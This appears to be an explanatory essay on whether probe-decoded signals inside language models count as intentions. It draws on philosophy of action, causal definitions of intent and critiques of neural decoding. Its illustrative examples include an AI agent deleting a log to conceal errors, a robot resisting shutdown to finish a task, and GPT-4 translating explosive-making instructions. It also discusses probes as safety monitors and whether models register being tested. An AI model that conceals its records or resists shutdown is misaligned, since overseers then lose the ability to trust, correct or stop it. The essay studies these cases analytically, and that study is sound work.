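# When a signal decoded from inside an AI system can be called its intention

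## What is claimed when a decoded signal is called an intention?

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms a person can follow. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and often examines the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers can often tell from these numbers what a model is about to write, and they tend to describe such results in words borrowed from human psychology. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would call on an external software tool. In some cases the classifier succeeded before the model had written any of its reasoning, and the researchers describe what it detected as an early "decision". Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding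 in LLMs*, read the next step of a programming task from a model's internals shortly before the model began writing it. They call the signal a goal, and say they use "goal" and "intent" interchangeably.

How well the signal predicts does not determine whether it should be called an intention. Sen Sharma and colleagues accept that their signal does not qualify as a goal on some accounts of goals.

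### From text to activations and back

A language model does one thing over and over: given a stretch of text, it computes how probable each possible next piece is. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention lets the vector for "it" take up information about "class". A second component then processes each vector by itself. Both components add their results to what was there before, so that, leaving out some technical adjustments,

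h(layer, position) = h(layer − 1, position) + attention's contribution + the second component's contribution.

These vectors h are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed by training that determine how each layer transforms the vectors it receives. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

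Nobody writes plans or goals into this machinery by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Researchers have to investigate what the layers compute on the way to the next token, because the training objective is not a full account of what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from this training history that the system can only ever predict tokens.

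*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example in which the model Qwen-3 14B receives the words "Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an". The word that fits next is "accountant". English puts the article before the noun, yet the noun determines whether the article is "a" or "an". So one can ask whether anything inside the model already related to accountants when it had read "is" but not yet written anything.

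### Probes, ablation and steering

The usual instrument for such a question is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether the model is going to write "accountant". A researcher collects several hundred unfinished sentences, some of which the model completes with "accountant" and some with other occupations. She runs each one through the model and saves the activation at the last word from one of the middle layers. Then she fits a formula to the saved vectors, most often a logistic regression:

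p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved activation, w is a list of adjustable numbers the same length as h, b is one more adjustable number, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for the "accountant" sentences and low for the rest. The language model's own weights stay fixed, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) states explicitly for its own probe.

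The test has to use sentences left out of the fitting, since a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers can memorise its examples. A property is decodable if the probe predicts it on new sentences better than a fair baseline does. The baseline is needed because a person who sees only the prompt can also guess "accountant". Probes are cheap to run once trained. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, they did better than language models at a classification task for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which makes them attractive as monitors.

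A successful probe shows that activations correlate with later text. To learn whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes a signal, for instance by setting it to zero. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, after which the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Steering adds or strengthens a signal by replacing the activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with the property and α sets the size of the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts steering among the most direct ways to tell a cause from a correlate. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses a well-known case in which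 researchers amplified a signal in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge constantly. A related technique, patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another.

### Belief, desire, intention and plan

Philosophers call belief, desire and intention propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. A person can take different attitudes to the same proposition. They may believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or think the chances are even, and each state leads to different behaviour.

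In *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, the University of Copenhagen philosopher of mind contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put beer there. If the fridge is empty, the belief is false, but the intention is only unfulfilled so far, and whoever has it will behave in ways that tend to fill the fridge. A belief is descriptive because it is supposed to match how things are, while an intention is directive because it is supposed to bring something about.

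Desires are directive too, but a person can have conflicting ones. Someone can want both to go to bed early and to see the late film, but she cannot sensibly intend both, and once she intends one, she has stopped deliberating for the time being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats intention as involving commitment, which is more than having one desire that outweighs the others. The commitment can exist long before any action, as when a reviewer intends to review a book she has yet to open. A plan is what such a person is committed to, and a reference entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, distinguishes the plan from the commitment by noting that one can admire a plan with no practical commitment to carrying it out. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to amount to commitment, and some hold that the object of an intention is an action,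 such as going home, rather than a proposition.

Chalmers points out two complications in applying this vocabulary to activations. First, people keep most of their attitudes even when they are not thinking of them. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, such standing attitudes would lie in the weights, and the activations would encode only the attitudes active at the moment. A probe on activations could therefore detect an active intention but would miss a dormant one. Second, many decoded signals correspond to single concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if a whole proposition is decoded, the model could be treating it as true, as a goal, or as a supposition for the sake of argument.

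### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a probe finds "accountant" in the activations at the word "is", and a researcher reports that the model intends to write "accountant". Her sentence could mean any of the following.

1. The signal predicts that the model will write "accountant".
2. The model represents "accountant".
3. That representation helps cause the model to write "accountant".
4. The representation works as a plan for writing "accountant".
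5. The model itself intends to write "accountant".

A probe can predict that a sentence will continue with "accountant" if the activations differ consistently between sentences that will and sentences that will not. If the prompt mentions financial records, for example, the activations reflect that, and the probe may have learned for itself that people who handle financial records tend to be accountants. In that case the connection between the records and the word lies in the probe. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* compares this to a mind-reader who knows German and examines the brain of someone who does not. By piecing together reactions to combinations of letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that appears whenever that person looks at a German verb, even though the person would still be unable to pick out a verb.

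Representation requires more. On Millière and Buckner's account, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be in error. In the example, the pattern would have to stand for "accountant" in particular, not bookkeeping in general, and later layers would have to use it because it does. Something would also have to count as an error, such as the pattern being active as a directive for "accountant" when the model goes on to write "auditor". A pattern that meets all three conditions might still have no influence on whether the word appears. A model continuing a story about an accountant might represent her occupation throughout, use that representation to keep the details of her working day consistent, and never write the word again.

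Ablation and steering can test whether the representation helps cause the word. If "accountant" becomes rarer when researchers remove the pattern and more frequent when they strengthen it, the pattern contributes to the outcome. A representation can also predict later text without influencing it. *Where's the Plan? (2026)*, a study of where models hold information about upcoming text, found that most of the models it tested carried such information at a line break but did not rely on it there. The strength of the influence also varies. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along the direction their probe had found, they reversed the model's choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark.

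A pattern inside a model can help cause a word without being a plan to write it. Someone who handles financial records could be an accountant or a bookkeeper. If the model writes "an" through some quirk of word frequencies, the article rules out "bookkeeper" and makes "accountant" the natural next word. The pattern for "accountant" could have been active all along and helped produce the noun without affecting the choice of article. Calling the pattern a plan means claiming that the model wrote "an" because "accountant" was to follow. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires this influence on the earlier word, and they report that changing the features for "accountant" changes how likely the model is to write "an".

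The claim that the model itself intends the word goes further still. A novelist can plan a villain's threats in detail without intending harm to anyone, and when a model writes as a character on a user's instructions, it is similarly unclear whose purposes the text serves. Intentions also involve commitment, and a pattern that steers the choice of an article and a noun and then fades settles very little compared with a decision to review a book. Some writers doubt that there is anything in the model to which an intention could belong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, argue instead that because people can reliably recognise when a model has answered a question, they are also justified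 in attributing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Anyone who agrees can say that a model intends something without ever having trained a probe, so it is possible to accept this last of the five claims without first establishing the other four.

How much it matters whether a decoded signal is called an intention depends on how the signal is used. A monitor that halts a model before it calls a dangerous tool only has to predict the call well. An explanation of why the model made the call must identify a cause, and an explanation in terms of goals must also identify the right attitude. Chalmers points out that it makes a great difference to safety whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has the war as its goal. The word "intention" matters most when assigning responsibility. Moral judgement is primarily concerned with intentional actions, according to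 the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, though people also blame a drunk driver for an injury he never meant to cause.

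## What does a state have to do to count as an intention?

People use the word "intention" in three ways. A clerk can intend to clear out a cabinet next week, she can empty a drawer with the intention of making room for new files, and she can shred a letter intentionally rather than by mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task of the philosophy of intention is to work out what unites these uses. Philosophers have given very different answers, and on some of them an intention is not an inner state, so no probe could find one.

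### Anscombe on reasons and self-knowledge

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe approached intention through action. In *Intention* (1957), she held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If someone asks the clerk why she is emptying the drawer, she can answer "to make room". "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "Why?" question, but it doesn't give a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", and it does begin with a question one person asks another.

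Anscombe saw that her definition might be circular, since it is hard to say what a reason for acting is without relying on the idea of intentional action. So she examined how people reject the question. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects it, but "no particular reason" is an answer, so idle doodling still counts as intentional. The first reply points to a second mark of intentional action, which is that people normally know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. A man signing a letter does not have to watch his hand to know that he is signing it, though he may have to look to see whether the pen has run dry.

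She also separated intentions from predictions. "I am going to be sick" and "I am going for a walk" both concern the speaker's future, but the speaker would defend the first with evidence that it will happen and the second with a reason for going. Similarly, a state in a language model that represents a later word could be an estimate that the word will come or a directive to produce it.

In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The two lists may match word for word, but if list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list and the shopper changes what is in the basket. Michael Thompson notes in his entry on Anscombe in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". The same difference separates descriptive from directive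 representations. To tell whether a probe had recovered a state like the detective's list or one like the shopper's, a researcher would have to create a mismatch between the state and the world and see which of them the system changes.

Anscombe thought none of this required an inner state that causes the action. If asked why she is carrying boxes upstairs, the clerk might say "I am clearing the cabinet" or "I am going to clear the cabinet", and Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between the two answers. Thompson and others have since argued that people who intend to do something are already on the way to doing it, however little progress they have made. If they are right, the evidence for an intention lies in how the steps of an activity fit together, and activations read at a single moment are poor evidence for it.

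The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that count against this view. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, even though blinking takes no preparation. A walker who intends to take the shortest way home may already have made a wrong turn, so that he can no longer take the shortest route. It is then hard to explain how his steps are aimed at that route unless he has an intention that represents it. Most philosophers of action now treat intention as a mental state, partly because of cases like these.

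### Davidson on causes, and causes that go wrong

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action by causing it. He used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude towards some kind of action together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The clerk wants more room and believes that emptying the drawer will provide it. Suppose she would also like to annoy her manager and believes that emptying the drawer will do that too. Either pair could justify what she does. If she did it only to make room, then on Davidson's account only the first pair caused her to do it.

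This account suits interpretability research well because it treats reasons as inner causes, and ablation can test for causes. But Davidson found a case in which the right attitudes cause the right behaviour and the behaviour is still not intentional. A climber is holding a companion on a rope. He realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that his grip loosens and the companion falls. His wish to save himself and his belief that letting go would do so caused the movement they would have justified, yet he did not drop his companion intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from attitude to action a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of giving a general account of the right kind of route.

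Something similar could happen in an experiment on a language model. Suppose researchers find a pattern that they take to be an intention to apologise, and strengthen it so much that the model just repeats a single word, which happens to be "sorry". A program that counted apologies would record a success, even though the pattern caused the word by disrupting the model's computation.

One common reply to Davidson's problem is that an intention has to guide behaviour, not just set it off. If the rope had been looped around the climber's wrist, someone who meant to let go would have unlooped it, but trembling would not have led him to do so. On this view, a single successful intervention cannot show that a state is an intention. A researcher would also need to change the circumstances while leaving the supposed intention in place, and check whether the behaviour adjusts to reach the same outcome.

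Davidson's early theory also could not account for intentions that a person has not yet acted on, like that of the reviewer who has not opened the book. He conceded this in 1978, and added that if such a state can exist before an action, there is no reason to deny that the same kind of state is present during the action.

### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman made these future-directed intentions the centre of his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, intentions are the elements of plans, which are usually partial. A woman decides in January to attend a conference in May, before she has chosen a train or a hotel. Her decision gives her the problem of how to get there. It also filters out conflicting options, so she turns down a wedding on the same weekend without weighing the two events again. She does not reconsider the decision every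 morning. Bratman thinks stable intentions let people coordinate with others and with their own later selves, despite having limited time to deliberate.

An intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. Suppose the 9:10 and the 9:40 train suit the traveller equally well. After she picks the 9:10, she still rates them equally, but she now sets an alarm and asks a friend to meet her at the other end. Adding a belief about what she will do is not enough to make an intention. A reluctant guest may want to miss his train and, knowing his habits, believe that he will, without having decided to miss it or taking any steps to make sure he does.

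Some philosophers, including J. David Velleman, still hold that an intention is a special kind of belief about one's own future that helps to make itself true. This view is unusually relevant to language models, because the text they predict becomes the text they produce. In people, expecting to say something is usually easy to distinguish from setting out to say it, but in a language model the same computation may serve as both.

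Bratman also argued that a state can guide behaviour towards an outcome without being an intention to bring it about. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. If she hits the left-hand target, she hits it intentionally, because she is aiming at it. But she is aiming at the other target in the same way. If aiming at a target were enough for intending to hit it, she would have two intentions that she knew could not both succeed. That would be irrational, yet she does not seem irrational. Bratman concludes that she intends to hit neither target, though she is trying to hit each.

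The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned ideas of this kind into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their theory centers on the persistent goal. An agent has one if it believes that something is not yet true, has chosen that it should become true, and will keep the goal until it believes either that the goal has been achieved or that it never can be. An intention is roughly a persistent goal to act. This definition specifies when a commitment should end as well as when it should last.

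### A causal test for what an action is meant to achieve

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot represent how much an agent values an outcome or what would have happened if things had been different. Their own definition relies on both. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have performed the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

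To make this precise, they describe the situation as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete way things could turn out. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each result is. The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if, for some alternative action a′,

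U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O held at the value that a would give it).

If the inequality holds, the alternative becomes at least as good as a once O is guaranteed, so O was the reason for preferring a. O can also be a group of outcomes, provided the group is minimal, meaning that the inequality would fail if any member were left out.

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a server deletes a log file. This frees disk space but also destroys the only record of past errors. The agent assigns a value of 10 to the free space, 0 to the record, and a penalty of 2 to the act of deleting. Deleting the file is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

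If the free space were guaranteed in some other way, say by installing a second disk, leaving the log alone would be worth 10, more than the 8 from deleting it. The agent would no longer have a reason to delete the log, so it intended to free the space. If instead the loss of the record were guaranteed, perhaps because the file had become unreadable while still taking up room on the disk, leaving the log alone would still be worth 0. The agent would still prefer to delete it, so the loss of the record was a side effect.

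The same calculation distinguishes this agent from others that behave identically. Suppose a concealing agent values the loss of the record at 10 and the space at 0, while an agent with mixed motives values each at 5. Deleting the log is worth 8 to all three agents. The table shows what leaving it alone is worth to each of them once a given outcome is guaranteed.

| Guaranteed without the agent's deleting anything | Tidying agent | Concealing agent | Mixed motives |
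|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The space is free | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The record is lost | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both of these | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The file is gone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For the agent with mixed motives, neither result alone removes the reason to act, since 5 is less than 8, but the two together do. The agent therefore intended both, so the definition has to allow groups of outcomes. The minimality condition excludes the lost record from the tidying agent's intentions, because the free space alone was enough to remove that agent's reason to act.

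The bottom row shows a means to an end. If another program removes the file, the space becomes free and the record disappears, so none of the agents has any reason left to delete the file. All three therefore intended the file to be gone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a strength of the approach, since someone who intends an end normally intends the steps that lead to it. In one of its examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off. The robot intends to stay on because it could not otherwise deliver the coffee.

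### What the test takes for granted

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on how the modeller divides up events. If "the file is gone" and "the record is lost" are a single variable, the tidying agent counts as intending to lose the record. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence. In their example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a man whose body will stop it before it reaches five others. The person intends only the collision if the model separates it from the death, but intends the death if the model treats the two as one event.

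Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the choice is compared with. In their example, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job at the same pay that his parents would have preferred, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. For the server, it may be more revealing to compare deleting the log with deleting an old cache of the same size, since both free the same space and the space is therefore not a reason to choose the log.

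The numbers are based on the agent's own beliefs. On some systems, a deleted file keeps taking up space for as long as another program has it open. If the tidying agent thinks there is an even chance of this, deleting is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If the space were held at whatever deletion would have achieved, leaving the file alone would be worth 5. Because 5 is more than 3, the agent intends to free the space, even if the attempt fails. But an agent that does not know the file contains a record cannot intend to destroy the record, even if deleting the file destroys it.

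Because these definitions depend on the agent's beliefs, they also handle a well-known case that resembles Davidson's climber. A man on his way to murder his uncle is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not believe that hitting the pedestrian would kill his uncle, so on these definitions he did not intend to kill him that way. The climber is harder, because he knew what letting go would do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that when his grip failed he no longer had any alternative, and that an act without alternatives is not intended. That gives the right answer, but the modeller must first decide that the climber was no longer choosing, which is what an account of deviant causal chains was supposed to explain.

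Ward and colleagues adopt the central idea and correct a fault in it. They imagine a recommendation system that is rewarded when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest reward, but the system can't cause this. Under the earlier definition, the system intends only this outcome. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring it about. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

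Nobody can simply read a language model's probabilities and utilities off its weights, so Ward and colleagues also propose a version that uses only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always behaves optimally, even after an outcome is guaranteed, and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. In demonstrations with GPT-4, they told the model that its goal was to get the user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

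Another demonstration gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The same problem can arise in other uses of the test, because a sentence added to a prompt to guarantee one outcome may also change the model's other beliefs. For example, an agent that reads "there is plenty of disk space" may also conclude that someone is checking the disk.

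The behavioural definition helps identify what an agent is trying to achieve, but it assumes that there is an agent, so even a clean result doesn't show that there is one. A thermostat also changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed, since it stops heating when the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues say that the definition covers a very broad range of systems and becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

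An agent can be to blame for a side effect it did not intend. In a case discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not intend to poison the people inside, yet he poisons them intentionally. The causal test would show that he lacks the intention, but not that he is blameless. The test also covers only what an action is for at the moment of choice. Bratman's conditions address whether the agent will stick to its decision later.

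### Five properties to test for

Williams, the Copenhagen philosopher, combines several of these conditions in *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, where he uses five properties to look for states inside a model that behave as intentions do. He relies heavily on Bratman for the last two. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, he says a state may have these properties to a greater or lesser degree, so whether it is an intention may have no clear yes or no answer. The five properties don't include Anscombe's knowledge without observation, so a model could have a state with all five and still be unable to report what it was doing.

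A state has a directive function if its job is to bring about what it represents. On the minimal reading of "job", the state only has to help cause what it represents, which researchers can test by steering. On a stricter reading, the state must exist because it has that effect. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but organisms have hearts because of the pumping. For a model, researchers would have to find out whether training produced or preserved the state because of its effect on what the model writes. The history of training matters because a model that is only learning to predict existing text does not act on its predictions.

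Intentions can also concern the distant future. A person can intend to snap her fingers now or to retire in thirty years. In a language model, one can count how many tokens, or steps of a longer task, separate the state from the outcome it affects. Removing the state early should change that outcome, even when the text in between stays the same.

An intention can specify an action precisely or leave the details open. A dancer may intend one exact movement, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job has not settled on an employer. To test which kind a candidate state is, an experiment could copy it into several unrelated contexts. If its content is "end the line with a rhyme", the model should produce different words in different poems, each fitting that poem's rhyme. If the same word appears every time, the content was probably that word.

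Commitment means that an intention settles a choice between incompatible options and then resists reconsideration. To test for settling, researchers can give a model two incompatible outcomes that are about equally attractive and see whether the state for one takes control while the state for the other loses influence. To test for stability, they can introduce new considerations after the choice. The state should persist through trivial ones but not through decisive ones, such as evidence that the goal is already achieved or has become impossible. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that people who are committed to one plan often keep another in reserve, and may even carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. A trace of the rejected option in a model's activations is therefore compatible with commitment, as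 long as that option is no longer competing for control.

The remaining property is a role in planning. Someone who intends to go abroad next summer has a reason to look for tickets and has to turn down work that would keep her at home. If a state plays this role in a model, inserting it should produce states directed at suitable means and weaken states directed at incompatible ends. Researchers can then block the usual means. A model that is planning should find another means to the same end, whereas a model with a fixed association between end and means should carry on as before or fail.

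The properties depend on one another, as Williams points out. Abstract intentions need planning because something has to fill in the details, and planning needs some commitment because an agent that keeps reconsidering what to do never works out how to do it. Most of the properties also presuppose a directive function. A weather forecast can reach days ahead and be as vague as "rain in the north", but it isn't an intention because its function is to predict the rain, not to bring it about.

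## Does decoding something show that the system represents it?

A state can have most of the properties Williams lists only if it represents something. The usual evidence that it does is a successful probe, and neuroscientists were drawing conclusions about the brain from similar evidence by the early 2000s. Whether that evidence justified their conclusions is disputed, and most of the arguments also apply to language models.

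### The decoder's dictum

In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a scanner looks at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which varies with neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers train a classifier to tell the two tilts apart from the pattern across voxels, then test it on new trials. If the classifier beats chance, they often conclude that the brain region containing those voxels represents tilt. This conclusion relies on the principle that success in decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this principle the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

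The dictum is more plausible than it may sound. If the brain represents tilt in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read that pattern, so the information must be recoverable. On many accounts of neural coding, the brain reads such patterns by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. The classifier therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for the parts of the brain that read the pattern. Researchers already distrust more flexible classifiers, which can extract features that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy too. Given enough voxels, a linear classifier will usually find some weighted sum that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum.

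*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) uses the primary visual cortex, or V1, as its main example. V1's neurons are known to respond to orientation, and classifiers decode orientation from V1 easily, but nobody is sure how. A typical voxel contains about 40,000 neurons, so their preferences for different orientations should cancel out. The classifier may be picking up on voxels that happen to contain slightly more neurons of one kind, a large-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. On any of these explanations, the classifier relies on a quirk of the data that the brain may never use, so its success doesn't show that V1 represents orientation, even though V1 does.

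The brain area V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Most of its cells encode the direction of movement, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in an experiment by Seymour and co-workers, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, a classifier decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. This counts against a milder version of the dictum, on which only the region with the best decoding represents the property. Failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that a region doesn't represent it. In one part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons show that the area strongly represents face identity, but classifiers applied to scanner data could not recover it.

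Ritchie and colleagues think a decoded pattern can predict what a person does without the brain using it in that form, though a defender of the dictum might disagree. In one study of shape recognition, researchers could decode shape from two visual areas, but only in one did decoding succeed on trials the volunteers got right and fail on trials they got wrong. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as some evidence that this area guides the answer, but not as proof, because a region can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether people see a certain visual illusion, probably because V1 affects later areas that determine the response. Most claims about decoded intentions in language models also start from a prediction of the model's behaviour, so the same objection applies to them.

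Ritchie and colleagues propose to fix this problem by connecting the structure of the activity to a psychological model of behaviour. Models of decision-making predict that people respond more slowly to borderline cases. In two studies, people did take longer to categorise a picture when its activity pattern lay close to the classifier's boundary. This would be odd if the brain could not read the patterns. Ritchie and colleagues say only that such results point the way forward, and the results are still correlations.

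De-Wit and colleagues trace the mistake to how information is understood. If a wire connects a thermostat to a heater, the heater could be designed to run for as long as current flows, or to switch on or off with each pulse. Someone who measures only the current can't tell what it means, because that depends on how the heater responds. They argue that neuroscientists often treat the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can receive. A probe also makes the experimenter the receiver, but in a language model the receivers that matter are the later layers.

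### What a probe can learn and what a model can leave unused

Probing studies of language models have had a problem much like the one with flexible brain classifiers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then built a control task by giving every word a random label, so that "dog", say, might always count as type 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26 for the linear probe, so the network's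 high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task rewards pure memorisation and is a poor match for a real linguistic task, because it gives a word the same label everywhere. In English, by contrast, "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the models' activations with about 80 per cent accuracy, against 50 by guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. With random vectors instead, accuracy fell to just over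 60 per cent. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted a letter at random into half the strings, and probes could still detect it well above chance.

Those models are obsolete, but the gap between carrying information and using it has also appeared in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])". Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information made no difference to accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4. However, further experiments suggested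 that the attention mechanism does use the depth information to determine which positions to attend to, so "unused" may be too strong. The result also comes from models with only two layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping certain activations changed the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

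Control tasks are still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, reports selectivity alongside accuracy. Many researchers now also compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that identified emotions with 63.6 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent for chance and 10.6 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A classifier based on word frequencies, with no access to the model, scored 54.6 per cent, only 9 points below the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for a probe that detects unsafe requests. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, and that a failed linear probe shows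 only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the model.

These precautions do not cover every choice an experimenter makes. Instead of training a classifier, researchers often find a direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this method as a way of measuring whether models register that they are being tested. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. With one pair, the correlation between model size and score was +0.94. Changing only the wording for ordinary use turned it into −0.82. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Noël describes this as a fault in the measurement and leaves open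 whether models represent being tested. A direction labelled "intends to deceive" could have the same fault if it came from a single pair of prompts.

### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the Stanford philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out what else a researcher would need to show. Her three conditions are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, which match those that Millière and Buckner set. She pairs each condition with a test and offers the three as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

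The test for information is a successful probe. Let Z be the property, h the activation, and H a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is how much uncertainty about Z disappears once h is known. The remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h), can't be greater than the probe's expected prediction loss. If a property is as uncertain as a coin toss, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it. A bad probe guarantees very little, since a better one might exist.

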